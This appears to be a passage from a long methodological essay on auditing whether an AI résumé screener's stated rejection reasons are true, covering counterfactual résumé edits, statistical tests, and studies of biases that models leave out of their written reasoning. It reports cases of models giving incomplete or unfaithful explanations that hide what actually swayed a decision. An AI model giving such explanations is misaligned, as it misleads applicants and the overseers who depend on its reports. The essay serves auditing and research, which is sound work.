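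A screener could avoid much of this trouble by giving C a fuller reason. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) argues that an explanation should also mention the factors it assumes stay fixed. "With testing experience, you would have passed if you had also known SQL" is true of C, and an experimenter can check it by comparing the 60 with the 66.

### Finding an effect that the decision hides

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for a score. C's score rises from 55 to 61 with SQL, which confirms that the lack of SQL counted against C even though the decision stays the same. Graded measures can reveal such differences in other tests of explanations too. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) examined how far models' answers depended on their written reasoning. For the Qwen model, graded measures showed a difference between knowledge tasks and reasoning tasks that disappeared when the researchers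 counted only changed answers.

The drawback of asking for a score is that the decision may not depend on it. For two of the models Roy and colleagues tested, even the best cutoff only roughly matched the shortlisting decisions. A repair that raises the score is weaker evidence about the original rejection, because asking for a score may have changed how the model weighed the résumé. If the employer's own system already produces a score, this problem doesn't arise.

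An experimenter could also test applicants near the cutoff, where a small effect can change the decision. These could be real applicants, or the experimenter could create one by adding the same unrelated strength to both versions of C's résumé. With 9 points for leadership, C would score 64 without SQL and 70 with it, so adding SQL would change the decision. This shows that SQL can matter to someone like C, but not that C, who has never led a project, would have passed with SQL.

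Near the cutoff, though, everything else has more effect too, including chance and irrelevant sentences. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often models abandoned their answers when a user disagreed. On moral questions, disagreement consistently had more effect when the model was already close to changing its answer. On arithmetic questions, each model had at most four usable borderline cases, too few to estimate the increase. Borderline applicants may be just as scarce for a model that gives clear-cut judgements.

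For an overdetermined rejection, the best approach is to repair the gaps both separately and together, which for C requires all four versions of the résumé. If we knew only that C got through with both gaps repaired, testing experience alone might have been enough. Comparing the version with both repairs to the one with only testing experience added shows that adding SQL raised C's score from 60 to 66.

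The number of versions doubles with each gap, so three gaps need 8 versions and ten need 1,024. The points for each gap also may not simply add up, since a second missing skill might lower the score more or less than it would alone. Roy and colleagues therefore included extra terms for two or three changes made together when they estimated the effect of each qualification. If C was also rejected for something the model never mentioned, such as a career gap, repairing both stated gaps could still leave C below the cutoff.

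None of these repairs tests whether SQL is a strict requirement. Testing that still means removing SQL from an otherwise strong applicant. If someone scoring 80 falls to 74 and still passes, SQL isn't required, though lacking it may still have counted against C. If the model rejects this applicant, SQL might be required or might just carry a very large weight, so an even stronger applicant is worth trying. However, a strong applicant is a poor choice for detecting a small effect from decisions alone, because the score starts so far above the cutoff.

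If SQL is worth 6 points to everyone, the remedies give these results:

| Remedy | What it shows | What remains false or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Score C with and without SQL | Lacking SQL counted against C | C would have passed with SQL (false) |
| Test a version of C near the cutoff | SQL can decide a case like C's | C, as the résumé stands, would have passed with SQL (false) |
| Repair C's gaps separately and together | Lacking SQL was enough to keep C out, even with testing experience | Adding SQL alone would have been enough (false) |
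| Remove SQL from a strong applicant | SQL isn't a strict requirement | Lacking SQL counted against C (untested) |

### Separating an effect from chance

For one applicant, the evidence comes from repeated calls. Twenty calls may be too few if the applicant is far from the cutoff. In the first example, SQL raised the shortlisting rate to 9% for the applicant averaging 55. At that rate, we'd expect about two shortlistings in 20 runs, with a 15% chance of none. If the answers never vary, as in Rastogi's unedited repeats, more calls with the same text add nothing.

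However, repeated calls can't replace a larger number of applicants. Twenty runs on each of 50 applicants give 1,000 answers but only 50 independent cases. To study a screener's general behaviour, the experimenter can reduce each applicant's runs to one decision per version, such as the majority answer, and then compare the repair with the control edit.

McNemar's test looks only at the discordant pairs. If the repair has no more effect than the control, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The test asks how surprising the observed split would be. With b pairs favouring the repair and c favouring the control, the simplest version calculates

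z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and treats a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 as significant at the 5% level.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes 21 children who were tested for a lung problem before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven had the problem only afterwards and one had it only before. The formula gives z = 6/√8 = 2.12 and a p-value of 0.034. An exact calculation treats the eight changes as coin tosses. Of the 256 possible sequences, 18 split 7 to 1 or more unevenly, so the p-value is 0.070. Only the first p-value is below the usual 5% threshold.

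A compromise called the mid-p test counts half the probability of the observed split, which here gives a p-value of 0.039. Fagerland and colleagues recommend it over the exact test, which is too cautious. Across the 9,595 scenarios they calculated, the mid-p test's false alarm rate never exceeded 5%. The exact test, which Rastogi used, needed about 49 pairs on average to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point difference, compared with 43 for the mid-p test.

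Before running an experiment, we can calculate how many discordant pairs it needs:

discordant pairs = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

Here p is the share of discordant pairs we expect to favour the repair. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If p is 0.7, the answer is about 47.

To find the total number of applicants, we divide by the share of pairs that are discordant. If that is 8%, close to the share in Rastogi's first set of questions, we need about 590 pairs. The calculation is very sensitive to p:

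| Share of discordant pairs favouring the repair | Discordant pairs needed | Total pairs if 8% are discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 | about 2,430 |
| 70% | 47 | about 590 |
| 80% | 20 | about 250 |

*The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* describes how to do a similar calculation in the free program G*Power, which takes the odds ratio instead of p. A 70% share corresponds to an odds ratio of 70/30, or 2.33.

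Using applicants near the cutoff would reduce the total number of pairs needed, because more pairs would be discordant. If 25% were discordant, about 190 pairs would be enough for a 70% share, but the result would apply only to borderline applicants.

Testing many reasons further increases the number of applicants needed. Under Holm's correction, the smallest p-value in a family of twelve tests has to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. If 70% of discordant pairs go in the same direction, we'd need about 83 of them instead of 47 for an 80% chance of meeting that threshold, which means roughly 1,040 applicants. So it's worth choosing the few comparisons that matter most before collecting data.

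### What a non-significant result leaves open

Suppose an experiment produces 16 discordant pairs, as Rastogi's attempted replication did, and the true share of such pairs favoring the repair is 70%. An exact McNemar test would be significant only if the pairs split at least as unevenly as 13 to 3. That would happen only 25% of the time, so the experiment would usually miss the effect.

To show that a reason had practically no effect, we need an equivalence test. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain the usual procedure in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*. The experimenter chooses a margin, the range of effects too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out an effect beyond either end. In practice, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two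 one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

For example, suppose adding SQL to a résumé raises its average score by 0.3 points, scores have a standard deviation of 3, and we decided beforehand that any difference under 2 points is negligible. With 20 runs of each version, the 90% interval is from −1.3 to +1.9, which supports the conclusion that SQL's effect was negligible. With five runs of each, the interval is from −3.2 to +3.8. The estimate is the same and neither result is significantly different from zero, but the smaller experiment doesn't rule out an effect of several points.

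The margin should be based on the claim being tested. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that halves the force of a muscle, possibly by making it more acidic. If halving the force would take a change of about 0.3 pH units, researchers might set the margin at 0.1. A change within that margin would be evidence that acidity alone does not explain the drug's effect.

The same reasoning applies to applicant A, who scored 60 with a cutoff of 65. If A would have passed with SQL, SQL must be worth at least 5 points. Even the experiment with five runs rules that out, because its interval ends at 3.8, but it can't rule out the weaker claim that lacking SQL counted against A. A small experiment can therefore refute the claim that a factor had a large effect without refuting the claim that it had some effect.

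The margin also has to be fixed in advance, as Lakens (2017) recommends in *Equivalence Tests*, because the conclusion can depend on it. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* reports two non-significant effects from experiments on jurors. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, the first result established equivalence and the second narrowly missed it (p = 0.051). Both would have shown equivalence with a margin of 0.25, and neither would have with a margin of 0.10. An experimenter who chose the margin after seeing the data could therefore have chosen the conclusion.

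Equivalence tests also exist for yes-or-no decisions, where the margin is a difference in shortlisting rates. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* describes a one-sided version for a trial that assessed each stroke patient both in person and by video. The researchers wanted to show that the video assessments weren't worse by more than a set margin.

Suppose we tested 590 rejected applicants and the 47 discordant pairs split 24 to 23. The 90% interval for the difference in shortlisting rates would be about −1.7 to +2.1 percentage points, which would establish equivalence with a margin of 3 points but not 2. This would only show that adding SQL rarely changed the decision. If most applicants were as far from the cutoff as C, SQL could still have raised every one of their scores. To argue that the reason had no influence, we need equivalence in the scores.

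### One applicant or the screener's usual practice

An experiment on many applicants can show that a screener usually responds to SQL, but SQL might still have made no difference to C. Even a careful test of C's résumé can't show how often the screener's other explanations are true. Asher and colleagues similarly describe explanations of the form "you would have got the loan with a higher income" as local, which means that they may be true of one applicant and false of another with the same income.

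Kline and Walters distinguish between an employer treating one particular application differently because of race and an employer's callback rates differing by race in the long run. Either is hard to establish for a particular company with only a few applications per employer. In their preferred model, only 17% of employers discriminate, so investigating every employer with a p-value below 0.01 would produce mostly false accusations.

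They solve this by combining the evidence about one employer with what is known about the others. Suppose an employer receives two applications with White-sounding names and two with Black-sounding names, and calls back only the White pair. If race made no difference, an employer making two callbacks would choose that pair one time in six, so the result alone is weak evidence of discrimination. But Kline and Walters estimate from Bertrand and Mullainathan's data that, of the employers who made two callbacks, at most 56% were not discriminating and 34% chose only the White pair. The probability that an employer who chose only the White pair isn't discriminating is therefore at most (1/6 × 0.56)/0.34, or 27%.

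We can use the same method to calculate how much an unchanged decision should count against a stated reason. Suppose a larger audit found that lacking SQL lowered the score in 80% of the rejections where a screener cited it. Among 1,000 such rejections, the stated reason is true in 800 and false in 200. Suppose also that adding SQL changes the decision in half of the true cases, because the applicants in the other half are too far below the cutoff, and in 5% of the false cases by chance. The decision then stays the same in 400 true cases and 190 false ones, so a reason that fails the test has a 68% chance of being true, down from 80%.

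Now suppose the experimenter records scores and can detect the effect in 95% of the true cases, with the same 5% false-alarm rate. Only 40 of the true reasons would fail, along with 190 of the false ones, so a reason that failed would have a 17% chance of being true.

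## What else changes when one qualification changes?

Those calculations assume that adding SQL to a résumé changes only whether the applicant has SQL. But an edit can also change other facts on the page, what the model infers about the applicant, or how much the applicant's other strengths count. The trade-off excuse is then available again, because the twin differs from the original in more than the cited factor.

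### Edits that change several facts at once

Suppose an applicant started work in 2014, has never had a break, and used SQL only in a job from 2018 to 2021. Deleting that job removes SQL but also cuts the applicant's experience from twelve years to nine and leaves a three-year gap. If the experimenter closes the gap by moving the first job three years later, the applicant appears to be about three years younger. Extending the other two jobs fills the gap without making the applicant look younger, but then the applicant seems to stay longer with each employer.

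The years since someone's first job equal the years worked plus the years out of work, so the experimenter can't take away three years of work without changing one of the other two numbers. Holding a number fixed can also affect how an applicant is judged. Neumark points out that in studies of age discrimination, employers may think worse of older applicants who have only as much experience as younger ones.

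To vary a skill and little else, the experimenter can usually change what the applicant did in a job and keep the employer, title and dates the same. For example, "Wrote SQL queries for monthly sales reports" could become "Compiled monthly sales reports in spreadsheets". If the cited factor is a quantity, such as years of experience, no single edit will isolate it. The experimenter can make two edited copies of the application, one with an earlier start date and one with an employment gap filled, and see whether both score higher than the original. The earlier date may make the applicant seem older, and filling the gap makes their work history more continuous, but neither side effect alone would explain both increases.

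### What readers infer from one detail

Even a one-line edit may change what a reader believes about everything else. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied this problem in experiments that describe an imaginary situation to people, vary one detail and compare their answers. Two versions are information equivalent if they leave readers with the same beliefs about the background. If Z marks which version someone reads and B is a belief about the background, then

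B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

has to hold for every reader. Assigning the versions at random doesn't guarantee this. It makes the two groups of readers alike, but each version can still suggest different things to them.

In their main experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it wasn't. The researchers then asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, so that its present form of government could hardly have caused any differences readers reported. Readers of the democratic version were more likely to think that the country was rich, mostly Christian, mostly white and allied with the United States. Beliefs differed significantly on all ten characteristics surveyed. If these readers were also less willing to attack the country, the reason might have been that they thought it was a rich ally, rather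 than that it was a democracy.

Telling readers that the scenario was general and not about any real country didn't help. Stating the country's trade, alliances and military strength narrowed the differences on those and closely related points but seldom removed them, and large differences remained on religion and region. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided the form of government, so readers had little reason to connect it with the country's religion. In the story, a gunman shot the president, who either survived, leaving the democracy intact, or died, after which the army took over.

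People were less willing to attack a democracy in all three versions of the scenario. So a difference in background beliefs is a reason to check a result, but it doesn't by itself show that the result is wrong.

A line about SQL might make an applicant look more senior, better at mathematics or more recently trained. As with the gunman, an experimenter could have the skill arise from something the applicant didn't choose, for example "Wrote the monthly sales queries after the company moved its records to a SQL database". That suggests less about the applicant's ambition than a SQL course taken at weekends would. But it is hard to convince readers that something happened by chance. In another experiment by Dafoe and colleagues, an employer allocated childcare places by lottery, and readers who had won a place still had a somewhat different impression of the employer from those who had lost.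 Perhaps winning suggested that there were plenty of places.

How much these other changes matter depends on the stated reason. If the reason was that A would have passed with SQL, it makes no difference whether SQL helped directly or by making A look more senior, since a real applicant who added SQL would benefit from the same inference. It does matter if the reason was that A lacked the skill itself, or if someone defends the different decisions by pointing to the twin's apparent seniority.

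### What a model fills in

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found the same problem when a language model played the part of a shopper. They told GPT-4o-mini the price of a grocery product and asked it to fill in blanks about the situation, using 40 products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the usual price. They changed only the current price, but when it was higher, the model also filled in a higher price for its previous purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a later expiry date.

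These inferences may have distorted the model's decisions. Among 991 people who answered similar questions, fewer were willing to buy as the price rose. The model became more willing at first and then less willing, even when the researchers left out the price of zero. This makes some sense if the model took a high price to mean that everything in the shop was expensive.

Screening models probably make such inferences too. In the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, Gemini marked freelancers down for charging less than the client had offered, and one of its explanations was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience". It apparently made this inference even though the profiles stated each freelancer's years of experience. The explanation might be unfaithful, but the penalty is real, and it's hard to see why clients would mind a lower price unless they took it as a sign of something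 else.

The fill-in-the-blank questions are easy to adapt. The experimenter can show the model either the original or the twin and ask for the applicant's seniority, years of relevant experience and approximate age. These questions could influence the screening decision, so they belong in fresh sessions. If the model estimates that the twin has two more years of experience, the edit needs rewriting. Dafoe and colleagues call checks of this kind placebo tests, and recommend asking about beliefs that the edit could plausibly shift and that would affect the outcome. The answers are limited evidence about the screening decision, because a model may infer something when asked about it that played no part when it was screening.

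Stating more facts to block unwanted inferences can backfire. When Gui and Toubia told the model the price of a product competing with Coca-Cola, its simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never otherwise. Real shoppers aren't that attentive. In another test, the researchers increased the number of characteristics describing each simulated customer from 14 to 30. The model's predictions of real people's choices improved at first and then got worse. A line such as "no management duties", added to stop a model from inferring seniority, might likewise become a new reason for rejection.

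Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy was to tell the model that the price had been drawn at random. This reduced the errors of every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. The remedy suits their purpose of predicting what people would do. It would be a mistake in a test of a stated reason, because the screener that rejected A was not given this information, and a model told that it is in an experiment may behave differently.

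### When one strength changes the value of another

The twin keeps the text of A's other strengths, but the new qualification may change how much those strengths are worth. Suppose a screener starts at 60, adds 6 for SQL and 9 for leadership, and subtracts 6 if the applicant has both. The employer might think that someone who leads a team can leave the queries to others. The possible scores are then:

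| Qualifications on the résumé | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 60 |
| SQL only | 66 |
| Leadership only | 69 |
| Both | 69 |

SQL adds 6 points to an applicant's score, but only if the applicant hasn't led a project. Statisticians call this 6-point difference an interaction. Applicant A has neither qualification and would pass the cutoff of 65 with SQL, so a repair edit that adds SQL correctly confirms the stated reason. Applicant B has led a project, so the same edit wouldn't raise the score.

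Earlier, we treated that pair of results as a sign of unfairness because the screener seemed to deduct points from A for lacking SQL but none from B. Here the screener applies one rule to everybody, and part of the trade-off excuse is true, since B's leadership did make up for its lack of SQL. The excuse still can't explain why A and A's twin received different decisions. But we can't assume that a gap that lowered A's score by 6 points also lowered B's by 6.

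To distinguish this screener from one that simply lets B off, the experimenter has to cross the two qualifications, which means making all four versions of each résumé. The table shows how many points SQL would add:

| Applicant | If leadership replaces SQL for everyone | If the screener lets B off |
|---|---|---|
| A, without leadership | 6 | 6 |
| B, with leadership | 0 | 0 |
| A, with leadership added | 0 | 6 |
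| B, with leadership removed | 6 | 0 |

The first two rows, which a simple repair test would produce, are identical. Exchanging the leadership experience is the only way to tell whether the special treatment goes with the qualification or with the person.

This comparison needs scores, because a yes-or-no decision can appear to show an interaction even when the points are simply added together. With no deduction, SQL would add six points to both A and B, taking A from 60 to 66 and B from 69 to 75, but the decision would change only for A.

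The best evidence on the size of such interactions suggests that they are small, but it comes from one model. In Hoffmann and colleagues' crossed design, the scores that Gemini gave freelancers were close to a plain weighted sum. The penalty for too little experience was about 2.25 points, and it was only 0.066 points smaller for a freelancer with a bachelor's degree than for one with a master's. The penalty for having quite different skills from those required was 0.014 points larger for the freelancer with a bachelor's degree. Differences between demographic groups were similar in size. For example, the skills penalty was 0.019 points smaller for a man with an Arabic-sounding name than for one with a European name. A repair test on one of these freelancers would therefore be a good guide to what the same repair would do for another. The scores of a model that reads ordinary résumés might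 depart further from a weighted sum, and a crossed design would be needed to find out.

Some combinations of qualifications make no sense, so an experimenter can't test every one. Hoffmann and colleagues couldn't give a badge or a rating to freelancers who had completed no projects, so they used five believable reputations instead of every combination. Dafoe and colleagues describe the same limit in surveys, where adding details makes a scenario more likely to describe something that doesn't exist. If a résumé said that an applicant had led a department but never had a job, a model would probably treat the whole résumé as unreliable.

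### One fact, several wordings

An experimenter has to put the repair into words, and the model may respond to the words. Rastogi's repairs, for instance, were more fluent than the control sentences. The effect of presentation can be large, as Chen and Xiao's rewriting experiment showed. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, they broke the results down by the kind of change:

| Change in presentation | Share of comparisons that changed |
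|---|---|
| Scrambled layout, as if a program had extracted the text badly | 47% |
| More polished prose | 40% |
| Paragraphs instead of bullet points | 38% |
| Padding | 25% |

Qwen wasn't a good screener, giving the stronger candidate a higher score only 56% of the time, so another model might rank these changes differently. The figures also overstate how often a winner became a loser, since a win that became a tie also counts as a change. Chen and Xiao report no reruns of unchanged résumés, so chance may explain part of the effect.

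Content lost in rewriting the résumés probably explains few of the changed results. The results of two simple keyword-matching formulas changed in only 4% and 5% of comparisons, which suggests that the rewritten résumés kept nearly all the relevant terms. Both formulas put the stronger candidate first slightly less than half the time, so their consistency doesn't make keyword matching a better way to screen. Using the prompt format that each model was trained on didn't solve the problem. It raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 29% to 58%, but the share of comparisons with changed results also rose, from 36% to 46%.

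These results suggest keeping the twin's layout identical to the original's. If a language model writes the repair, its polished sentence may stand out in an otherwise plain résumé. The same model should therefore write the control too, or rewrite the whole résumé before anyone makes either edit.

A more general remedy is to write the repair and the control in several ways. Suppose five wordings of the SQL line raise A's average score by 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 points, and five control sentences change it by −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The average difference is 5 points, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 7.3. An experimenter who used only one sentence of each kind could have found a difference anywhere from 1 to 9 points. Running that one pair a hundred times would give a very precise estimate of the effect of those two sentences, but it might still be a poor estimate of the effect of SQL itself.

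### Traces of the applicant's background

An edit can also reveal something about who the applicant is. "Built a SQL database for a Vietnamese community association" adds a skill, some volunteering and a hint about ethnicity. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao tested how well models pick up such hints when a résumé has no name.

One study created 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and varied only a closing section on activities and interests, which pointed to an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or to none. Earlier research had attributed most of the leakage of applicants' backgrounds to the languages they listed, so every résumé listed only English. The models had to name the applicant's background or reply that they couldn't tell. They named the intended background 76% of the time overall and every time when the clues were explicit. With the faintest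 clues, the rate ranged from 9% for one model to 69% for another.

A model can recognize someone's background without acting on it. When the models scored the résumés for suitability, any common difference between the minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100, far too small to explain a gain of several points from a repair. The shortlisting decisions are less informative because most of the models shortlisted everybody. All the résumés met every mandatory requirement, so the experiment doesn't show how a hint about background might affect an applicant near the cutoff.

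A repair edit can avoid most of these traces by staying within a job that the applicant already has. If the skill has to come from somewhere new, the control should mention the same place, for example "Booked rooms for a Vietnamese community association". Asking the model to guess the applicant's background from each version, in separate sessions, shows whether the edit has revealed anything about it.

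Forcing a model to choose between two résumés can produce a difference that looks like discrimination. When the models had to choose between a résumé with the closing section and one without it, they chose the one with the section 65% of the time if the section was neutral, and 59% to 63% of the time if it hinted at a background. The models seemed to prefer the résumé with more content, whatever the addition was. In forced choices against an Anglo version, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, which would normally suggest severe discrimination, but the disparity disappeared when the models could declare a tie. A repaired résumé also has more content than the original, which is another reason to compare it with a control edit and to score the versions separately.

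### Reasons too vague to edit

Some reasons don't specify anything an experimenter could add to an application. If a model rejects A for "poor fit", the problem might be A's industry, a long commute, the tone of the cover letter or nothing in particular. "Limited career progression" is more specific but still combines several facts. Changing A's three successive analyst jobs to analyst, senior analyst and head of analysis also gives A leadership experience and probably suggests a higher salary and better references.

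Dafoe and colleagues had similar trouble with race. They repeated an experiment on whether Americans were less willing to support a welfare applicant named Latoya than one named Emily. When they added an assessment of the applicant's quality as a worker, people's assumptions about the two women's work histories differed less. But people still made different assumptions about how likely each woman was to have grown up poor, or to have another child soon. The researchers couldn't think of a believable story in which chance assigned someone's race independently of everything else about them, partly because race isn't a single trait that anyone could change.

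If the model gives a vague reason such as "career progression", the experimenter can ask it, in the original session, which lines of the résumé led to its judgement and what would have changed it. An answer such as "no promotion in eight years" can be tested with a twin that has one promotion and the same duties. If the answer includes several factors, each needs its own twin. A positive result supports that reading of "career progression" but leaves the others open. The model may also have generated the more specific reason only when asked, so a failed test of it doesn't refute the original one.

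Expert review helps find the side effects of changing one qualification. Recruiters who don't know the purpose of the edit could read both versions and list every difference they consider relevant to the job. They could also rate each version for career progression, leadership and seniority. If the ratings for leadership rise as much as those for progression, the experimenter hasn't isolated progression. Experts can disagree, as they did about some of Roy and colleagues' edited résumés, so it's best to use several.

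If nobody can turn a reason into an edit, the experimenter should record it as "untestable" and report how many reasons fell into that group. Otherwise, a screener that gave a few specific, true reasons and cited only "fit" the rest of the time would look more faithful than it was.

### An older critique of matched pairs

Economists debated what matched pairs hold constant long before anyone audited a language model. In *Detecting Discrimination*, Heckman (1998) warned that audits can find discrimination where there is none and hide it where it exists. The article's figures, which Heckman (2018) reprints in lecture slides of the same name, come from studies in which pairs of actors applied for jobs. In Washington, only the White actor got the job in 19.1% of audits and only the Black actor in 5.8%. In Denver, the figures were 4.8% for the White actor and 8.3% for the Black actor. Heckman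 argued that such patterns might simply reflect how strong the researchers had made the applicants.

Part of the critique, developed with Peter Siegelman, concerns differences between the actors, which written applications mostly remove. The more troubling part is the one described earlier, about groups that vary differently in qualities a résumé doesn't show. Suppose that these hidden qualities have a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 1.5 in the other, with the same average. (Heckman used the same ratio in an example.) An employer who applies one cutoff to everyone would then hire at these rates:

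| Strength of the résumé, relative to the cutoff | Less varied group | More varied group |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 9% |
| −1 | 16% | 25% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 84% | 75% |

Researchers would wrongly conclude that the employer favoured the more varied group if they sent out weak résumés, and the less varied group if they sent out strong ones.

Neumark replies that résumés of different strengths make it possible to correct for this. Improving a résumé from −2 to −1 moves an applicant in the less varied group one standard deviation along the bell curve, but the same improvement moves an applicant in the more varied group only two-thirds as far, from −1.33 to −0.67. If the improvement is worth the same to both groups, the more varied group must have a standard deviation 1.5 times as large. Multiplying its positions by 1.5 gives −2 and −1, the same as the other group's, so the apparent discrimination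 disappears.

For this correction, Neumark has to assume that qualifications count equally in both groups. The hiring rates in the first two rows would be the same if both groups were equally varied but the employer gave the second group a bonus of 0.67 and only two-thirds of the usual credit for a better résumé. Researchers can partly check the assumption when the résumés vary in several ways. If the groups differ only in spread, every qualification should have less influence in the more varied group, by the same proportion.

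Neumark applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, where better résumés had helped applicants with White-sounding names more than those with Black-sounding names. In the usual analysis, a Black-sounding name reduced callbacks by about 3 percentage points. After the correction, employers' lower valuation of these applicants appeared to reduce callbacks by 5.4 to 8.6 points, and greater variation in their hidden qualities appeared to offset 2.8 to 6.2 points of this. The estimates are imprecise, and the difference in variation wasn't statistically significant.

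Neumark and Rich later applied the correction to the ten studies that had suitable data (*Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*). The findings of discrimination in housing held up. In the labour market, just over half of the estimates fell to nearly zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some may have lost significance only because the corrected estimates are less precise, but the critique clearly matters in practice.

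Much of this criticism no longer applies when the auditor controls everything the model reads. There are no actors whose manner could reveal anything, and a model without a search tool knows nothing about A beyond the application and the instructions. The test also concerns only one screener, so it avoids Heckman's objection that audits study the average employer, whereas the level of discrimination in a market depends on the employers at the margin.

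The problem of unequal variation shrinks too. As Neumark notes, employers who see only identical résumés should all make the same decision, unless they differ from one another or make random errors. With a single model, only random errors remain, and the experimenter can measure them by running each version repeatedly. These errors can still distort yes-or-no decisions, but they don't push an average score up or down.

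The auditor controls the words in an application, but what the model infers beyond them remains a problem. The auditor can, however, test the assumption behind Neumark's correction, that a qualification counts equally under both names. Unlike an employer, a model will score the same applicant with and without SQL under each name, so the auditor can compare how much SQL changes the score.

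## Can a reason pass the test while another influence goes unmentioned?

Suppose adding SQL gets applicant A shortlisted and the control edit makes no difference. The stated reason passes the test, but something else, such as a career gap or an unfamiliar name, may also have counted against A without appearing in the model's explanation.

In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) distinguish unsound explanations, which cite something that had no influence on the answer, from incomplete ones, which omit something that did. An explanation can be both unsound and incomplete.

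### A true reason that leaves something out

Three hypothetical screeners each give A 60 points, five below the cutoff, and cite A's lack of SQL as the reason for rejection. The first adds 6 points for SQL and ignores A's career gap. The second adds 6 for SQL and subtracts 6 for the gap. The third ignores SQL and subtracts 9 for the gap.

| Version of A's résumé | Counts only SQL | Counts SQL and the gap | Counts only the gap |
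|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60, rejected | 60, rejected | 60, rejected |
| SQL added | 66, shortlisted | 66, shortlisted | 60, rejected |
| Career gap filled | 60, rejected | 66, shortlisted | 69, shortlisted |

Adding SQL identifies the screener that counts only the gap, because its reason is unsound. The other two respond identically to that edit, although one of them would have shortlisted A without SQL if A had no career gap. We can only tell them apart by editing the gap, which neither mentioned.

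Any short reason leaves something out, so not every omission is a serious fault. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning is a compressed account of its decision, and that we can't reasonably expect it to include every influence. This argument is a fair defence of a screener that doesn't mention a slightly untidy layout. It is much weaker if the omitted factor alone would have changed the decision, or if the employer never wanted the model to consider it.

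### Searching for unmentioned influences

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for influences that models don't cite. They had seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, make yes-or-no decisions on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The models reasoned in writing before each decision.

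To find possible unmentioned influences, the researchers gave 30 sample applications for each task to another model, OpenAI's o3, and asked it which characteristics might sway a biased reader. It didn't see the screening models' answers, so it couldn't simply copy the reasons they gave. For each characteristic, it proposed two opposite edits, such as adding and removing fluency in Spanish. Other models then made the edits and discarded pairs that seemed to differ in anything else. Of the 260 characteristics proposed for hiring, 90 passed these checks.

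A characteristic counted as an unmentioned influence if McNemar's test showed that it shifted decisions in one direction, after a correction for the number of characteristics tested, and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the discordant pairs. Repeating a fact from the application didn't count as citing it, but dismissing the fact as irrelevant did.

The search found 52 unmentioned influences. They changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. Some examples:

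| Task | Model | Characteristic | Change in acceptance rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | Male instead of female | −5.1 |
| Hiring | GPT-4.1 | Name associated with Black people | +3.4 |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Fluent Spanish | +4.0 |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | +6.0 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | +4.4 |
| Admissions | QwQ-32B | Female instead of male | +6.0 |

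All the gender effects favoured women, and all the racial effects favoured minority applicants. The racial results agree with those for most of the recent models in the name-swap audit by Gao and colleagues.

In one pair of loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a janitor described as Caucasian, saying that an income of $156,564 seemed implausibly high for the job and might indicate fraud. It approved the same application when the janitor was described as African American, calling the income strong. If we had tested the stated reason by giving the rejected applicant a better-paid occupation, Claude might well have approved the loan. The reason would then have passed the test without showing us whether ethnicity had also affected the decision.

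That pair is only an illustration, though. The models judged each version once, with some randomness in their answers, so any single decision could have changed by chance.

The models mentioned the largest influences. In examples from the hiring task, living near the job raised the acceptance rate by 20 points and showing a willingness to learn raised it by 18, and the models cited these factors in every discordant pair. This is fairly reassuring evidence that the influences they leave out are smaller. But a model can leave a factor it usually mentions out of a particular explanation. In another hiring test, proficiency in English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in only 79% of its responses.

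I trust the results on gender and race more than the one on Spanish, because changing a name or pronoun adds almost no text to a résumé. Arcuschin and colleagues compared languages in a small follow-up on four other models. Adding Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while adding French or German changed it by −2.5 to +2.0 points, so an extra line about any language doesn't seem to be enough to produce the Spanish effect. But in a separate check on Gemma 3 12B, adding a willingness to relocate raised acceptance by 2.2 to 3.1 points, compared with 0.7 to 2.6 for Spanish. A control edit for each addition would have helped separate the effect of its content from the effect of adding text.

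A low count of unmentioned influences doesn't make a model fair. Grok had three of the 52, partly because its responses mentioned applicants' backgrounds. Its ordinary responses cited one race-related characteristic 67.5% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and sometimes counted an applicant's background in favour of admission. Grok is therefore an exception to the remark in *Thought Branches* that models' reasoning about résumés virtually never mentions ethnic or gender bias.

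### Comparing influence with mention

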